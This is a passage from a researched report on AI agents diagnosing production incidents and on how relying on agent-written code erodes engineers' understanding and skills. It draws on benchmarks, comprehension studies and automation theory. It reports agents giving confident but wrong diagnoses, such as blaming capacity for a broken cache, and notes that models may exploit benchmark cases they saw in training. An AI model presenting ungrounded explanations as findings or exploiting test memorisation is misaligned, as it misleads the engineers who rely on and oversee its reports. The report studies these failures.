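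*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues a broader set of 16 reasoning failures. Some concern evidence, such as citing an alert that doesn't exist or blaming a component that only detected a symptom, and others concern the course of the investigation. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one explanation too early, repeating steps without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence contradicted it. When one of these was present, a right answer was at least 45% less likely.

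The catalogue is more useful as a list of things to watch for than as a measure of current agents. Riddell and colleagues studied old open-weight models, some of them very small, and even the best was usually wrong. GPT-5, another language model, labelled the failures in some 3,000 investigations, although two of the researchers checked 30 of them. Hard cases can also cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers, so correcting the reasoning might help less than the figure suggests.

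Lu and colleagues tried to correct these mistakes by adding instructions to ground each claim in evidence and verify the conclusion. They tested the instructions on two further benchmarks. Accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 points in every combination of agent and model they tried, so at least some of the mistakes are avoidable.

Engineers see the same kind of mistake in live systems. In a March 2026 talk, Alex Palcuie of Anthropic praised how Claude reads logs but said it had mistaken a broken cache for a capacity problem. The mistake is easy to make because requests the broken cache would have answered go to the servers behind it and overload them. Adding servers leaves the cause in place, much as shortening the storage time would have done at the web shop.

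Anthropic's account of using Claude on call for build failures and Google's account of its AI operations tools are more favourable. Both companies sell AI models, which is a reason to give their accounts somewhat less weight. Build failures are also a relatively easy test. A build is the automatic process that turns code into a program ready for release, and engineers can usually rerun a failed one to find out quickly whether the agent's explanation was right, which they can't do for many production failures.

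### Causes that merely sound right

An agent that has no access to telemetry can still give a convincing explanation of an incident's cause. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 reports of real incidents from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. They gave eight language models the title and a short summary of each incident, without the sentences that revealed its cause, and asked them to write the cause. This is much like pasting a description of an outage into a chatbot and asking what went wrong.

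In April 2022, for example, Gmail delivered messages late around the world for about an hour. Google later explained that a configuration change had affected how Gmail managed its traffic. A model could not have worked this out from the title or summary. It could have guessed correctly, because configuration changes cause many outages, but it could equally have suggested a full queue or a failed server, and an outsider would have found any of these plausible.

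The researchers scored each answer by its similarity to the real explanation. On the measure meant to capture meaning, each model's top answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 for every provider. Tran and colleagues warn that an answer can score highly and still identify the wrong cause. For example, if a model had written that a configuration change affected how Gmail filters spam, most of the words would match the real explanation, but an engineer who believed it would inspect the wrong part of the system. On the same measure, the older GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5.2 for all five providers, which may reflect its phrasing more than its skill at diagnosis.

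We therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often models invent causes. It does show that sounding like an engineer's explanation is little evidence that an explanation is correct. The leaders in Undo's survey who blamed hallucinations for wrong diagnoses may have been thinking of explanations like these.

### Faults that somebody planted

CloudIR-Bench uses real incidents but includes no telemetry. The other benchmarks do include it, but researchers or competition organisers caused nearly all of their faults on purpose, mostly in small demonstration systems. For example, they cut off a service, overload a processor or enter the wrong port number. Causing the faults has the great advantage that the right answer is known, but it leaves out much of what makes real incidents difficult.

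The researchers keep only faults that they know an agent could find. Bi and colleagues excluded 56 of the cases they screened because the telemetry contained no evidence of the fault, and 69 because something else was already going on before the fault. Wang and colleagues dropped 46 of 800 planned faults that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. These exclusions are sensible for a fair test, since nobody can diagnose a fault that leaves no trace, but they mean the scores apply only to failures with adequate telemetry and usually a single cause. Microsoft's outage had several causes, and its engineers had to gather data from separate internal systems, whereas an agent in RCAtlas finds everything in one folder.

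Someone has also already noticed the failure, and the agent is told the period when it occurred. Silent failures, such as the gift-card orders at the web shop, never reach this stage.

The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the cases in training. Bi and colleagues told Codex not to identify where a case came from, but it could still use anything it had learned about the case in training. One of their datasets has faults planted in only five services of each system, so a model that recognised it could guess the faulty service correctly a fifth of the time. That dataset supplied 27 of the 90 cases, and the SQL agent scored 94% on them.

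Agents working on real incidents might have help that these tests don't provide, such as a list of recent releases, notes from earlier incidents and a colleague to ask. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful investigations of incidents with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the online shop but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on TrainTicket, perhaps because incidents with similar symptoms often had different causes there.

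For code that agents wrote, the greatest gap is between naming the faulty component and finding the defect inside it. If Friday's failure at the web shop were a case in RCAtlas, an agent would get full marks for answering "checkout", but the team would still have to find out that the cache ignored the country. Agents are good at repairing a defect once somebody has described it, but "checkout is broken" is far too vague a description.

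Cloud-OpsBench comes closest to testing this step, because in 98 of its cases the researchers had altered the code, for example to return a wrong value or pass arguments in the wrong order. It classes these cases and performance problems as its hardest, and the best model solved 58% of that group on the online shop. On TrainTicket, the hard cases were performance problems in which every service still looked healthy. GPT-5 solved none of them, and the best model solved 29%. Newer models would probably do better on both sets of cases.

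Even those altered programs are small, and the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. None of these benchmarks is designed to test an agent on code that agents have written and modified over several years in a large company's system. Such a test would require a company to share its incidents, its telemetry and a reliable record of what caused each failure. It still could not score an agent's answers in the cases that matter most, where nobody found the cause, because there would be no known answer to compare them with.

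## How people lose understanding of code they did not write

When an agent's diagnosis is wrong, someone else has to find the fault, or at least notice the mistake. Whether people can do this depends on what they know about the system. Four decades ago, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important part of that knowledge is not in the code.

### Naur's theory of programming

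Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, concluded that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how running the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. By "theory" he meant a working grasp of the program that lets someone explain why each part is the way it is and see where a change would fit.

The web shop's cache keeps each delivery charge for ten minutes. Anyone can read the number in the code, but not the reason for it. Perhaps the warehouse updates its tariffs every 15 minutes, so an hour would be too long, or perhaps ten was a guess and any other number would do. An engineer who wants to change it needs to know which is true. A comment could give the reason, but few people also write down what else they tried or which parts they were unsure of.

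Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A second team took over the compiler to extend it, with full documentation and advice from the original team. Several of its proposals still ignored features the compiler already had and would have spoiled the design with patches. The original team saw this at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing design. This is only one case, but the second team had far better documentation than most engineers get.

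Naur also thought that programs decay when people change them without this grasp, in a passage quoted in *Peter Naur*, a page of reading notes on the essay. If he was right, an agent can deliver working code for which nobody has ever built a theory. An engineer who works out the design and leaves only the typing to the agent may still understand the code very well, but nothing in the process requires her to understand it.

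### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in a course Storey taught on starting a company. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places and progress had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

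She distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people and builds up when a team loses its shared understanding faster than it renews it. Intent debt is in the records, which leave out the goals, limits and reasons behind the system, so neither a new colleague nor an agent can look them up.

The web shop could have all three kinds of debt. Two functions that both calculate delivery charges would be technical debt. The shop would have cognitive debt if no engineer could explain how the cache and the payment step fit together, and intent debt if it agreed its Norwegian tariff with the warehouse by phone and nobody wrote it down.

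An engineer investigating a failure can rebuild her understanding of the cache by studying it for some hours, but she can't learn the agreed tariff that way. Storey advises teams to record their intentions when they make a decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Perhaps nobody ever decided that the payment function should hide its errors, in which case there is no intention to recover.

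Storey also explains how people could fail to notice that they are losing their understanding of the code. She borrows the term "cognitive surrender" from Shaw and Nave, who use it for accepting an AI's output with very little scrutiny. They found that doing this raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. A team that accepted AI-written code this way would be a poor judge of how well it understood its own system.

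### Finding faults in code you generated

Storey's argument rests mostly on reasoning and on that one student team. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested part of that argument on 35 students, academic staff and professional developers.

Each participant received three small tasks in Java, such as calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. They solved one task themselves, solved another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, so that an easy task couldn't favour one condition. Participants knew that the study concerned AI and programming, but the researchers didn't tell them that it would test their understanding, because they might then have studied the code more than usual.

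The researchers then planted four faults in the code each participant had written and four in the code they had generated, for example by changing a plus to a minus or making a number too large by one. For the remaining task, the participant searched a ready-made solution with five faults. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it.

| | Self-written | Generated | Unseen |
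|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found faults that participants said they noticed from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |

Oertel and colleagues report in their abstract that participants were 20% faster with self-written code and found 11% more faults. Both figures compare raw averages, and the researchers did not test either separately for significance. They tested seconds per fault found, which combines speed and success. This was 21.7% lower for self-written code than for generated code, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true advantage could be large or close to nothing.

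The advantage of generated code over unseen code is much more certain. Participants needed 52% less time per fault in code they had generated than in unseen code (p < 0.001). Writing prompts, judging the answers and combining them evidently taught participants a lot about the code.

The chatbot also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, while adding only 30 seconds of searching. But participants missed one fault in five in generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own, and a missed fault can lose a company far more than the ten minutes saved.

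Because the experiment used planted faults, it probably overstates how well people find real faults in code they wrote. A participant who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus. In a real incident, the author usually wrote the defect, so there is no correct version to remember. For example, the web shop's cache ignored the country from the day the agent wrote it. An author might still remember the decision behind the mistake, but the experiment didn't test that kind of memory.

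Other features of the experiment could have led it to understate the gap. Each task required only one method, which is a short named piece of a program, and several participants expected the difference to grow with larger tasks. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that failed one of the tasks on every first attempt in the researchers' trials, so participants had to engage with its mistakes. Someone who delegates a whole feature to a strong agent may learn much less, and end up closer to a person reading the code for the first time.

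Oertel and colleagues found some support for this in an analysis they had not planned in advance. Participants who copied the task description into their prompts and kept most of the model's code were slower to find faults. Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

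Participants judged their own understanding fairly well. Before searching for faults, 33 of them rated how well they understood each solution, and those who gave higher ratings found faults faster. Twelve rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the generated code, three did the reverse, and 18 rated both the same. This is some evidence against the idea that people who use AI have no sense of what they don't understand. However, a person who has just finished a single method has much less to judge than a team responsible for a whole system.

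### Building a website with an agent

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a larger task and an actual agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so these students had to write most of the program themselves.

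Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions tailored to the code they had submitted. Some tested memory, for example by asking which of two equivalent snippets was in their program. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or how the page would behave if that code were changed. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the limited chatbot to help.

Students who used the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements than those who used the chatbot, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on understanding it (p < 0.002). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a typical student in the chatbot group scored higher than nearly 80% of those in the agent group.

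The gap is less alarming for diagnosis because it appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in questions about how the page would behave after a change. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what an engineer does in an incident than recognising a familiar snippet is. Each student got only about three such questions, though, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

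The agent's users also did about as well as the others on the added features, scoring slightly higher. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the better code the agent's users started from. When they adjusted for the quality of the first version, the chatbot group scored higher. That explanation is plausible, but in practice people who use agents do start from the agent's code. The result suggests that well-built code can make up for some missing understanding, at least when the program is small and the features are added the same day.

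Reviewing the agent's changes seemed to help, but students who did so still scored lower than the average student in the chatbot group. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. The seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, which could account for part of the difference.

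The study compares an agent with a restricted chatbot, not with unaided programming. Its participants were students using GPT-4.1, now an old model. The students knew they understood less with the agent but preferred it anyway, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

### Smaller studies and null results

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 developers learned a Python library that was new to them. According to a summary by Oertel and colleagues, those who had AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI generate the code. The quiz tested what they had learned about the library, not whether they understood a program they were responsible for. An on-call engineer needs both, since she can't follow code that depends on a library she never learned.

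In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao and colleagues had 15 participants work on existing code with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot made them faster and helped them pass more tests, but the researchers detected neither a loss nor an improvement in how well they understood the code. Participants who understood the code better had inspected and revised it more often. A study of 15 people can detect only large effects, so Copilot may still have somewhat improved or harmed their understanding.

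Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding between those who worked with AI and those who worked without it. They also grouped participants by how they used AI. Those who let it direct their work did well only while they had it, and they struggled to explain the code or apply what they had done to a new task. Researchers who worry about cognitive debt tend to cite this second result and leave out the first. The second result is also hard to interpret, because people who understand less to begin with may be the ones who let AI direct their work.

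The larger experiments therefore suggest that people do lose understanding, while the two small ones are inconclusive. How people work with the AI may matter as much as whether they use it. But these were short exercises with small programs, and participants never had to explain a live failure in code they had approved months before.

### What practitioners report

Most of the evidence on effects that take months to appear comes from practitioners' own accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources published between February 2025 and September 2026, most of them articles by people who build software.

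Cognitive debt stays hidden while the code works. The tests pass and customers get their features, so nothing prompts anyone to ask who understands the system. The gap becomes visible when somebody has to change the code or explain a failure. One author writes that a problem which used to take ten minutes to fix becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. Those times are illustrative rather than measured, but the risk is real for an on-call engineer, who could discover how little the team knows only while she is trying to fix a failure.

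Several authors describe how reviewers miss the debt. AI-written code often looks polished, which makes reviewers less suspicious. There is also more of it, so they read each change less closely. Others report that, as a result, engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust, and people who can easily build a new feature find it strangely hard to debug a function from six months ago.

These accounts can't show how common the problem is, and Tavantzis and colleagues don't claim they do. People with strong opinions about AI are more likely to write articles about it. The accounts also aren't independent. Storey, one of the review's authors, brought the term into wider use with a blog post in February 2026. The number of sources peaked the following month, and many of them respond to her. The researchers left out sources that only repeated her position, but some of the remaining agreement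 must come from people reading one another.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, heard from 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, most of whom also use agents in their daily work. These developers, by contrast, knew they were accepting code they didn't understand. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one of them said, adding that he had no choice but to keep going. Some teams handed later bugs back to an agent.

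Lyu and colleagues contrast this deliberate postponement with an unnoticed gap, but the same person can experience both. A developer who merges 2,000 lines without reading them knows she skipped something, but she doesn't know whether those lines include a cache that ignores the country. She therefore can't tell how much harm her decision may do or which part to study first. Her colleagues may not know she skipped anything, because they see an approved pull request with her name on it and assume she can explain it.

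The interviewees also complained about the code itself. One said that agents avoid reorganising existing code, even their own, and keep adding conditions to functions that are already very long. Another had found an unused function and a thousand lines duplicated elsewhere, and had to understand both versions of the duplicated code. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies and had started using agents unusually early, so other teams may not have these problems yet.

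### How long it would take to read the code

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner gave an extreme example of the scale at which agents write code. He said they ported Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

If the new version is about as long as the old one, the engineer would have had to read 101 lines a minute for eight hours a day to finish it in those 11 days, or 34 a minute around the clock. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, or 18 seconds a line, one careful reading would take 2,677 hours, or 335 eight-hour working days. Even someone who read ten times as fast would need 33 days, three times as long as the port took.

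A port is supposed to do the same thing as the original, so Bun's half-million-line port inherits a design that people already know and tests that already exist. Developers who could explain a part of the Zig version can still explain what that part is for. When the new version misbehaves, they can compare it with the old one. They may not know how the new code does the job, and that will matter if the translation introduced a fault.

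New features arrive without those advantages, and although they involve less code, there is still a lot to read. One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had begun to give up reading them. Reading one week's commits at 200 lines an hour would take a person between 50 and 100 hours. Another developer had not written any code himself for six months but thought he had submitted more than 100,000 lines in that time. Reading 100,000 lines at the same rate would have taken 500 hours, nearly half his working time.

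A team can divide the reading, and some code needs much less attention than other code. But understanding code takes more than reading it. The web shop's reviewer read all 400 lines, which might have taken two hours at this rate, and still didn't notice that the cache ignored the country.

### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

Storey argues that software has always depended on a team knowing enough between them, and on people knowing whom to ask, rather than on one person knowing everything. A sceptic could object that people never had the understanding they are said to be losing, since programmers have always copied code they didn't fully understand and relied on libraries they never read, and no single person in a large company has understood the whole system for decades. Storey agrees that this is how programmers have worked, and cites research from 1988 that found the same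 thing.

Suppose that the web shop's software has 20 parts and that each of its five engineers understands a different four, so together they understand the whole system. Agents then add another 20 parts that nobody studies. The engineers have forgotten nothing, but they now understand only half of the system. If a failure is equally likely to start in any part, the chance that one of them can explain the code where it started has dropped from 100% to 50%.

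No one person understood the whole system in either case, so the sceptic's observation doesn't distinguish them. But half of the parts no longer have anyone who knows why they work as they do, what their author assumed, or which alternatives failed. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly argue that one person's ignorance becomes a problem when nobody else on the team can fill the gap.

Real teams never understood as much of their code as the five engineers did, and code that nobody understands is not new. Storey claims that such code now accumulates faster and is harder to detect. The volumes of code that developers report make this credible, but researchers have not yet measured what share of a company's system at least one employee can explain, or whether that share is falling.

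Another objection is that people do lose understanding, but the loss doesn't matter. One of the developers in Lyu and colleagues' study compared agents to compilers. Programmers once distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but now hardly anyone looks at it. On this view, people will stop reading source code for the same reason, and will need to understand only their instructions to the agent.

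The comparison with a compiler works only as far as the instructions specify what the program should do. A compiler receives a complete program and has to preserve its meaning, so a programmer who understands the source code can predict the result. The instruction "Make the checkout faster" leaves almost everything open. The web shop's agent had to decide what to store, for how long, and for which carts, and nobody could have found its one wrong decision by studying the request. A port like Bun's is much closer to a compiler's job, because the old code already specifies most of these details. For new software, somebody would have to specify them in the instructions, and would build a good part of what Naur called the theory by doing so.

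## Dependence on agents for maintenance

An engineer who doesn't understand the code that failed has a good reason to give the failure to an agent, which is faster than she is and often right. But she may learn nothing about the code that way, so she will have the same reason to use an agent next time. After enough incidents, her team could lose the ability to investigate failures without agents.

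### How the cycle works

Suppose the web shop's engineer accepts the agent's wrong explanation that heavy traffic caused Friday's incident. She runs the shop's tests before merging the agent's repair, but they pass because they don't detect the original defect. The written review then gives traffic as the cause. When a later newsletter brings the refusals back, she and the agent both start from that review, which leaves them worse off than if they had no review.

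In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie finds Claude good at assembling a timeline but too quick to settle on a cause. He asks colleagues not to share the reviews it drafts until a person has checked them, because he says he has seen the truth get lost when unchecked documents spread through a company.

One developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described handing failures back to AI: "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent analyses and fixes the fault, and the developer then runs regression tests, which can catch a repair that breaks working features but can't show that the agent's explanation is right. Lyu and colleagues also asked 80 people who build such agents to rate 12 practices. Only 53.9% considered returning maintenance to AI effective, compared with 65.8% to 83.8% for the other practices.

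Each step of the cycle is plausible, but researchers have not shown that teams repeat it and understand less each time. Tavantzis and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people who no longer understand their systems rely more on AI for decisions they can't evaluate. They say this loop still needs investigation.

An engineer can also learn from using an agent if she asks for its evidence and tests its explanation herself. Palcuie describes a colleague, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, who used Claude to examine the logs and located a crash before Palcuie had read two pages of them. But he asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the fault and suggests undoing a release, and she only approves. He also worries that on-call engineers will be less motivated to fix underlying problems. They used to do so partly to avoid being woken again,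 and an agent that handles the alerts removes some of that pressure.

### Bainbridge's argument

The problem is older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined how automation affected the operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to and left the rest to the operator, including taking over when something went wrong. An operator who takes over is therefore likely to face a process that is already behaving strangely, and needs more skill than usual.

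Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. Bainbridge points out that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that knowledge of how a plant behaves develops only through using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called to a sudden failure can't do that.

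Asking people to supervise the automation doesn't solve the problem. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

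The same division of work is appearing in incident response. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes agents that resolve familiar kinds of network incidents about a hundred times faster than people do, which leaves engineers free for new kinds of failure. The paper presents this as a benefit, and it is one for engineers who would otherwise be woken at night. The approach also records senior engineers' knowledge in written procedures, so less of it is lost when they leave. But engineers used to practise on the familiar incidents. Palcuie expects that junior engineers who never handle them will be badly prepared for a large incident that the model can't fix.

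Bainbridge noticed that former manual operators were supervising the first automated plants, with skills that later generations would not have. Most of today's senior engineers similarly learned by writing and repairing code themselves. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, argues that companies which stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. One company could still hire experienced developers from elsewhere, but this won't work if most companies stop hiring juniors.

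### Whether engineers are losing skills

Direct evidence of skill loss among programmers or on-call engineers is thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, found no causal evidence for software, only industry data and self-reports. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest, but it tested how well developers learned an unfamiliar library, not whether they lost skills they already had.

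Claims about on-call work are mainly warnings. InfoQ (2026) reports one from Uptime Labs, which expects engineers to lose skills as AI does more of the investigation, while the engineers remain responsible for decisions they are less able to make. Uptime Labs sells incident drills, so it benefits if companies believe this.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports controlled experiments on simpler tasks, in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading comprehension, some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers then took away. After only 10 to 15 minutes of use, those who lost the assistant did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in that time, so this is more likely to be a loss of effort than of ability, and it might wear off quickly. Even a brief loss of effort would matter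 during an incident, because engineers often have to reject one explanation after another for hours to find the cause.

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, of doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics replied that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) adds that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over the period. On-call engineers may well be losing skills,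 but so far the only support for this is Bainbridge's reasoning and studies of other kinds of work.

### When agents and engineers make the same mistakes

An invented example shows how many more misdiagnoses a company could miss if its engineers stop checking the agents' work. Of the company's 100 incidents a year, agents misdiagnose 25 and engineers working alone misdiagnose 20. If the errors are independent, engineers are no more likely to be wrong about the incidents that agents misdiagnose than about any others, and both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.20 × 100 = 5 incidents. In the other 95, at least one of them is right, although they disagree in 35 of those and somebody has to test which diagnosis is correct. If the engineers accept the agents' diagnoses without checking, all 25 of the agents' errors go uncorrected.

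In practice, some incidents are hard for everyone, so the errors overlap more than this. If the agent's error rate is *p*, the engineers' is *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of incidents in which both fail is

*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With a correlation of 0.5, the company has nearly 14 joint failures a year instead of five. It could have at most 20, because the engineers misdiagnose only 20 incidents in total.

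Reading the agent's answer first can lead engineers to repeat more of its mistakes. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for mistaking a lost cache for a shortage of servers, and he expects that the same answer would immediately sway a new colleague. Working alone, the invented company's engineers would avoid 20 of the agent's 25 wrong diagnoses. If they read the agent's answers first and reject only ten of the wrong ones, 15 incidents stay misdiagnosed instead of five, even though the engineers' skills haven't changed.

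The company might try to replace the engineers' check with a second agent. If the second agent also misdiagnoses 25 incidents, and its errors are independent of the first agent's, both will fail in about six. But two agents built on the same model have had the same training, so they are likely to reach the same wrong explanation. The repeated runs by Bi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often this happens. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in about 13% of cases, and all three runs failed together in at least 6%, compared with the 0.2% or so expected if errors had been independent from one run to the next.

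A different model should help more, but few studies have measured how much. All eleven models that Patel and colleagues tested missed the defect involving generators, so different models can overlook the same defect. One example doesn't show how often this happens, though. A company choosing a second model needs to know how often both models fail on the same incidents, and it can't work that out from their separate accuracy scores.

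*AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a related precaution at Google, which isolates the agent that writes code from any agent that writes tests for it or reviews it, so that one doesn't pass its bias to another. The paper gives no figures for how well this works. Isolation should stop a reviewer from adopting the coding agent's reasoning, but agents that run on the same model may still share its blind spots.

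People can catch mistakes that agents share because they have other sources of information. A developer in Lyu and colleagues' study said that he sometimes has to ask a colleague why code is written the way it is, and that a model has no way to ask. Someone at the web shop can phone the warehouse about Norwegian tariffs. This advantage shrinks as agents write more of the code, because colleagues have made fewer of the decisions in it.

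### Losing access to the model

A team that depends on an agent also depends on the company that runs the model. Palcuie's team is an extreme case because its job is to keep Claude running, so when Claude goes down, the team has to repair it without Claude.

A company can lose its systems and its agent at the same time if both rely on the same supplier. In November 2025 an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). An online shop that used Cloudflare for its website and ChatGPT to diagnose faults could have been cut off from both its customers and ChatGPT.

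If the two failures are unrelated, short outages matter much less. *Grow fast and overload things*, a post on the software-failure blog Surfing Complexity, gives ChatGPT's uptime as 98.86%. At that rate, about one of the invented company's 100 incidents would begin while ChatGPT was down. *Life comes at you fast*, a later post on the same blog, reports that Claude Code's uptime had fallen below 99% over 60 days, which means more than 14 hours of disruption. An engineer can often wait an hour or two for an agent to come back online if she can limit the damage in the meantime.

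Longer interruptions are harder to wait out. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days, long enough for about five of the company's 100 incidents to occur. Access can also end for commercial reasons. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which sells coding agents, OpenAI said in late August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date, which gave Cursor and its customers about eleven weeks to prepare.

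A team can switch to another model if its tools allow it, but then it has to judge how well the new one diagnoses failures in the team's software, which is hard if the team has stopped diagnosing them itself. Lyu and colleagues found that providers' updates can change how an agent behaves even when its users have changed nothing, so a team that doesn't switch may still lose the behaviour it tested and have to make the same judgement.

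### The case for dependence

People already depend on a lot of software they have never read. The web shop runs on an operating system, a database and the payment provider's library, and none of the shop's engineers could repair any of them. Few people would call this a crisis, and it lets the engineers spend their time on the shop. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply similar reasoning to incidents. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the amount of work, and they want engineers to set limits on what agents can do and judge how well the agents perform.

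The pace at which agents improve strengthens this argument. Suppose a better agent misdiagnoses only five of the invented company's 100 incidents. Even if the engineers accept every diagnosis, no more incidents go wrong than when the old agent and skilled engineers checked each other and their errors were independent. The company also avoids the cost of keeping its engineers in practice. And a future agent may be able to explain today's code to people who need to understand it, unless the explanation depends on a decision that nobody recorded.

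However, the remaining five incidents are likely to be unusual, and they may do the most damage. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model of how much skill a company should maintain, involving a worker who is slower or less accurate than the AI lowers output today but builds skill that the company may need later. As the AI improves, the company needs that skill less often, and its workers get fewer chances to build it.

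Google's own design still relies on such skill. When its incident agent, AI Operator, can't find the cause of a failure, it passes the failure to an engineer with a record of its investigation. The engineer can learn from the record what has happened so far, which addresses part of Bainbridge's concern. But she then has to solve a problem that the agent couldn't, and she will have had less practice than engineers had before.

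The comparison with compilers and libraries is also limited because some of the reasons people trust those tools don't apply to agents. A given version of a compiler normally turns the same source code into the same program, so engineers can reproduce its mistakes. But one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees ran the same model with the same harness twice and got different scores. This variation matters more for diagnosis than for code an agent has already written. The web shop's cache does the same wrong thing every time, but an engineer who asks an agent twice what caused the failure may get two different answers.

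A bigger difference is how many companies use the code. When thousands of companies use the same library, one of the others will probably run into a fault first, and the fix may arrive before the shop notices anything wrong. Thousands of companies may also use the same coding agent as the shop and learn its general weaknesses. But only the shop runs the checkout code that the agent wrote, so no other company will find a fault in it before the shop's customers do.

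A well-run library also has a maintainer who can explain it and repair it for everyone. Some libraries have only one overworked volunteer, or nobody, and companies that depend on them take a risk similar to depending on agents' code. The company that supplies a model maintains the model, but not the shop's checkout. The engineer who approved the change is responsible for that, whether or not she can explain the change. Correcting the agent is also less reliable than fixing a library. Palcuie says he can add a note about the lost cache to Claude's instructions, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in other situations.

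Agents do best on replaceability because they write ordinary code, which another model or a person can take over without the original agent's help. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees would treat the code itself as replaceable too. His team would keep the specifications, the tests and the tools for running them, and have an agent generate new code when needed. In the survey, 67.1% of respondents rated this approach effective. At the web shop, though, a new agent could rewrite the checkout, pass every existing test, and still leave the country out of the cache again.

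## Restoring service when nobody can explain the failure

Teams often restore service without a diagnosis. On Friday morning, the web shop's on-call engineer got the checkout working by taking the bundle off sale, hours before anyone suspected the cache. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends preparing actions that help in many kinds of outage and that engineers can take without fully understanding the one they face. Mace argues that preparing these actions is far easier than speeding up diagnosis.

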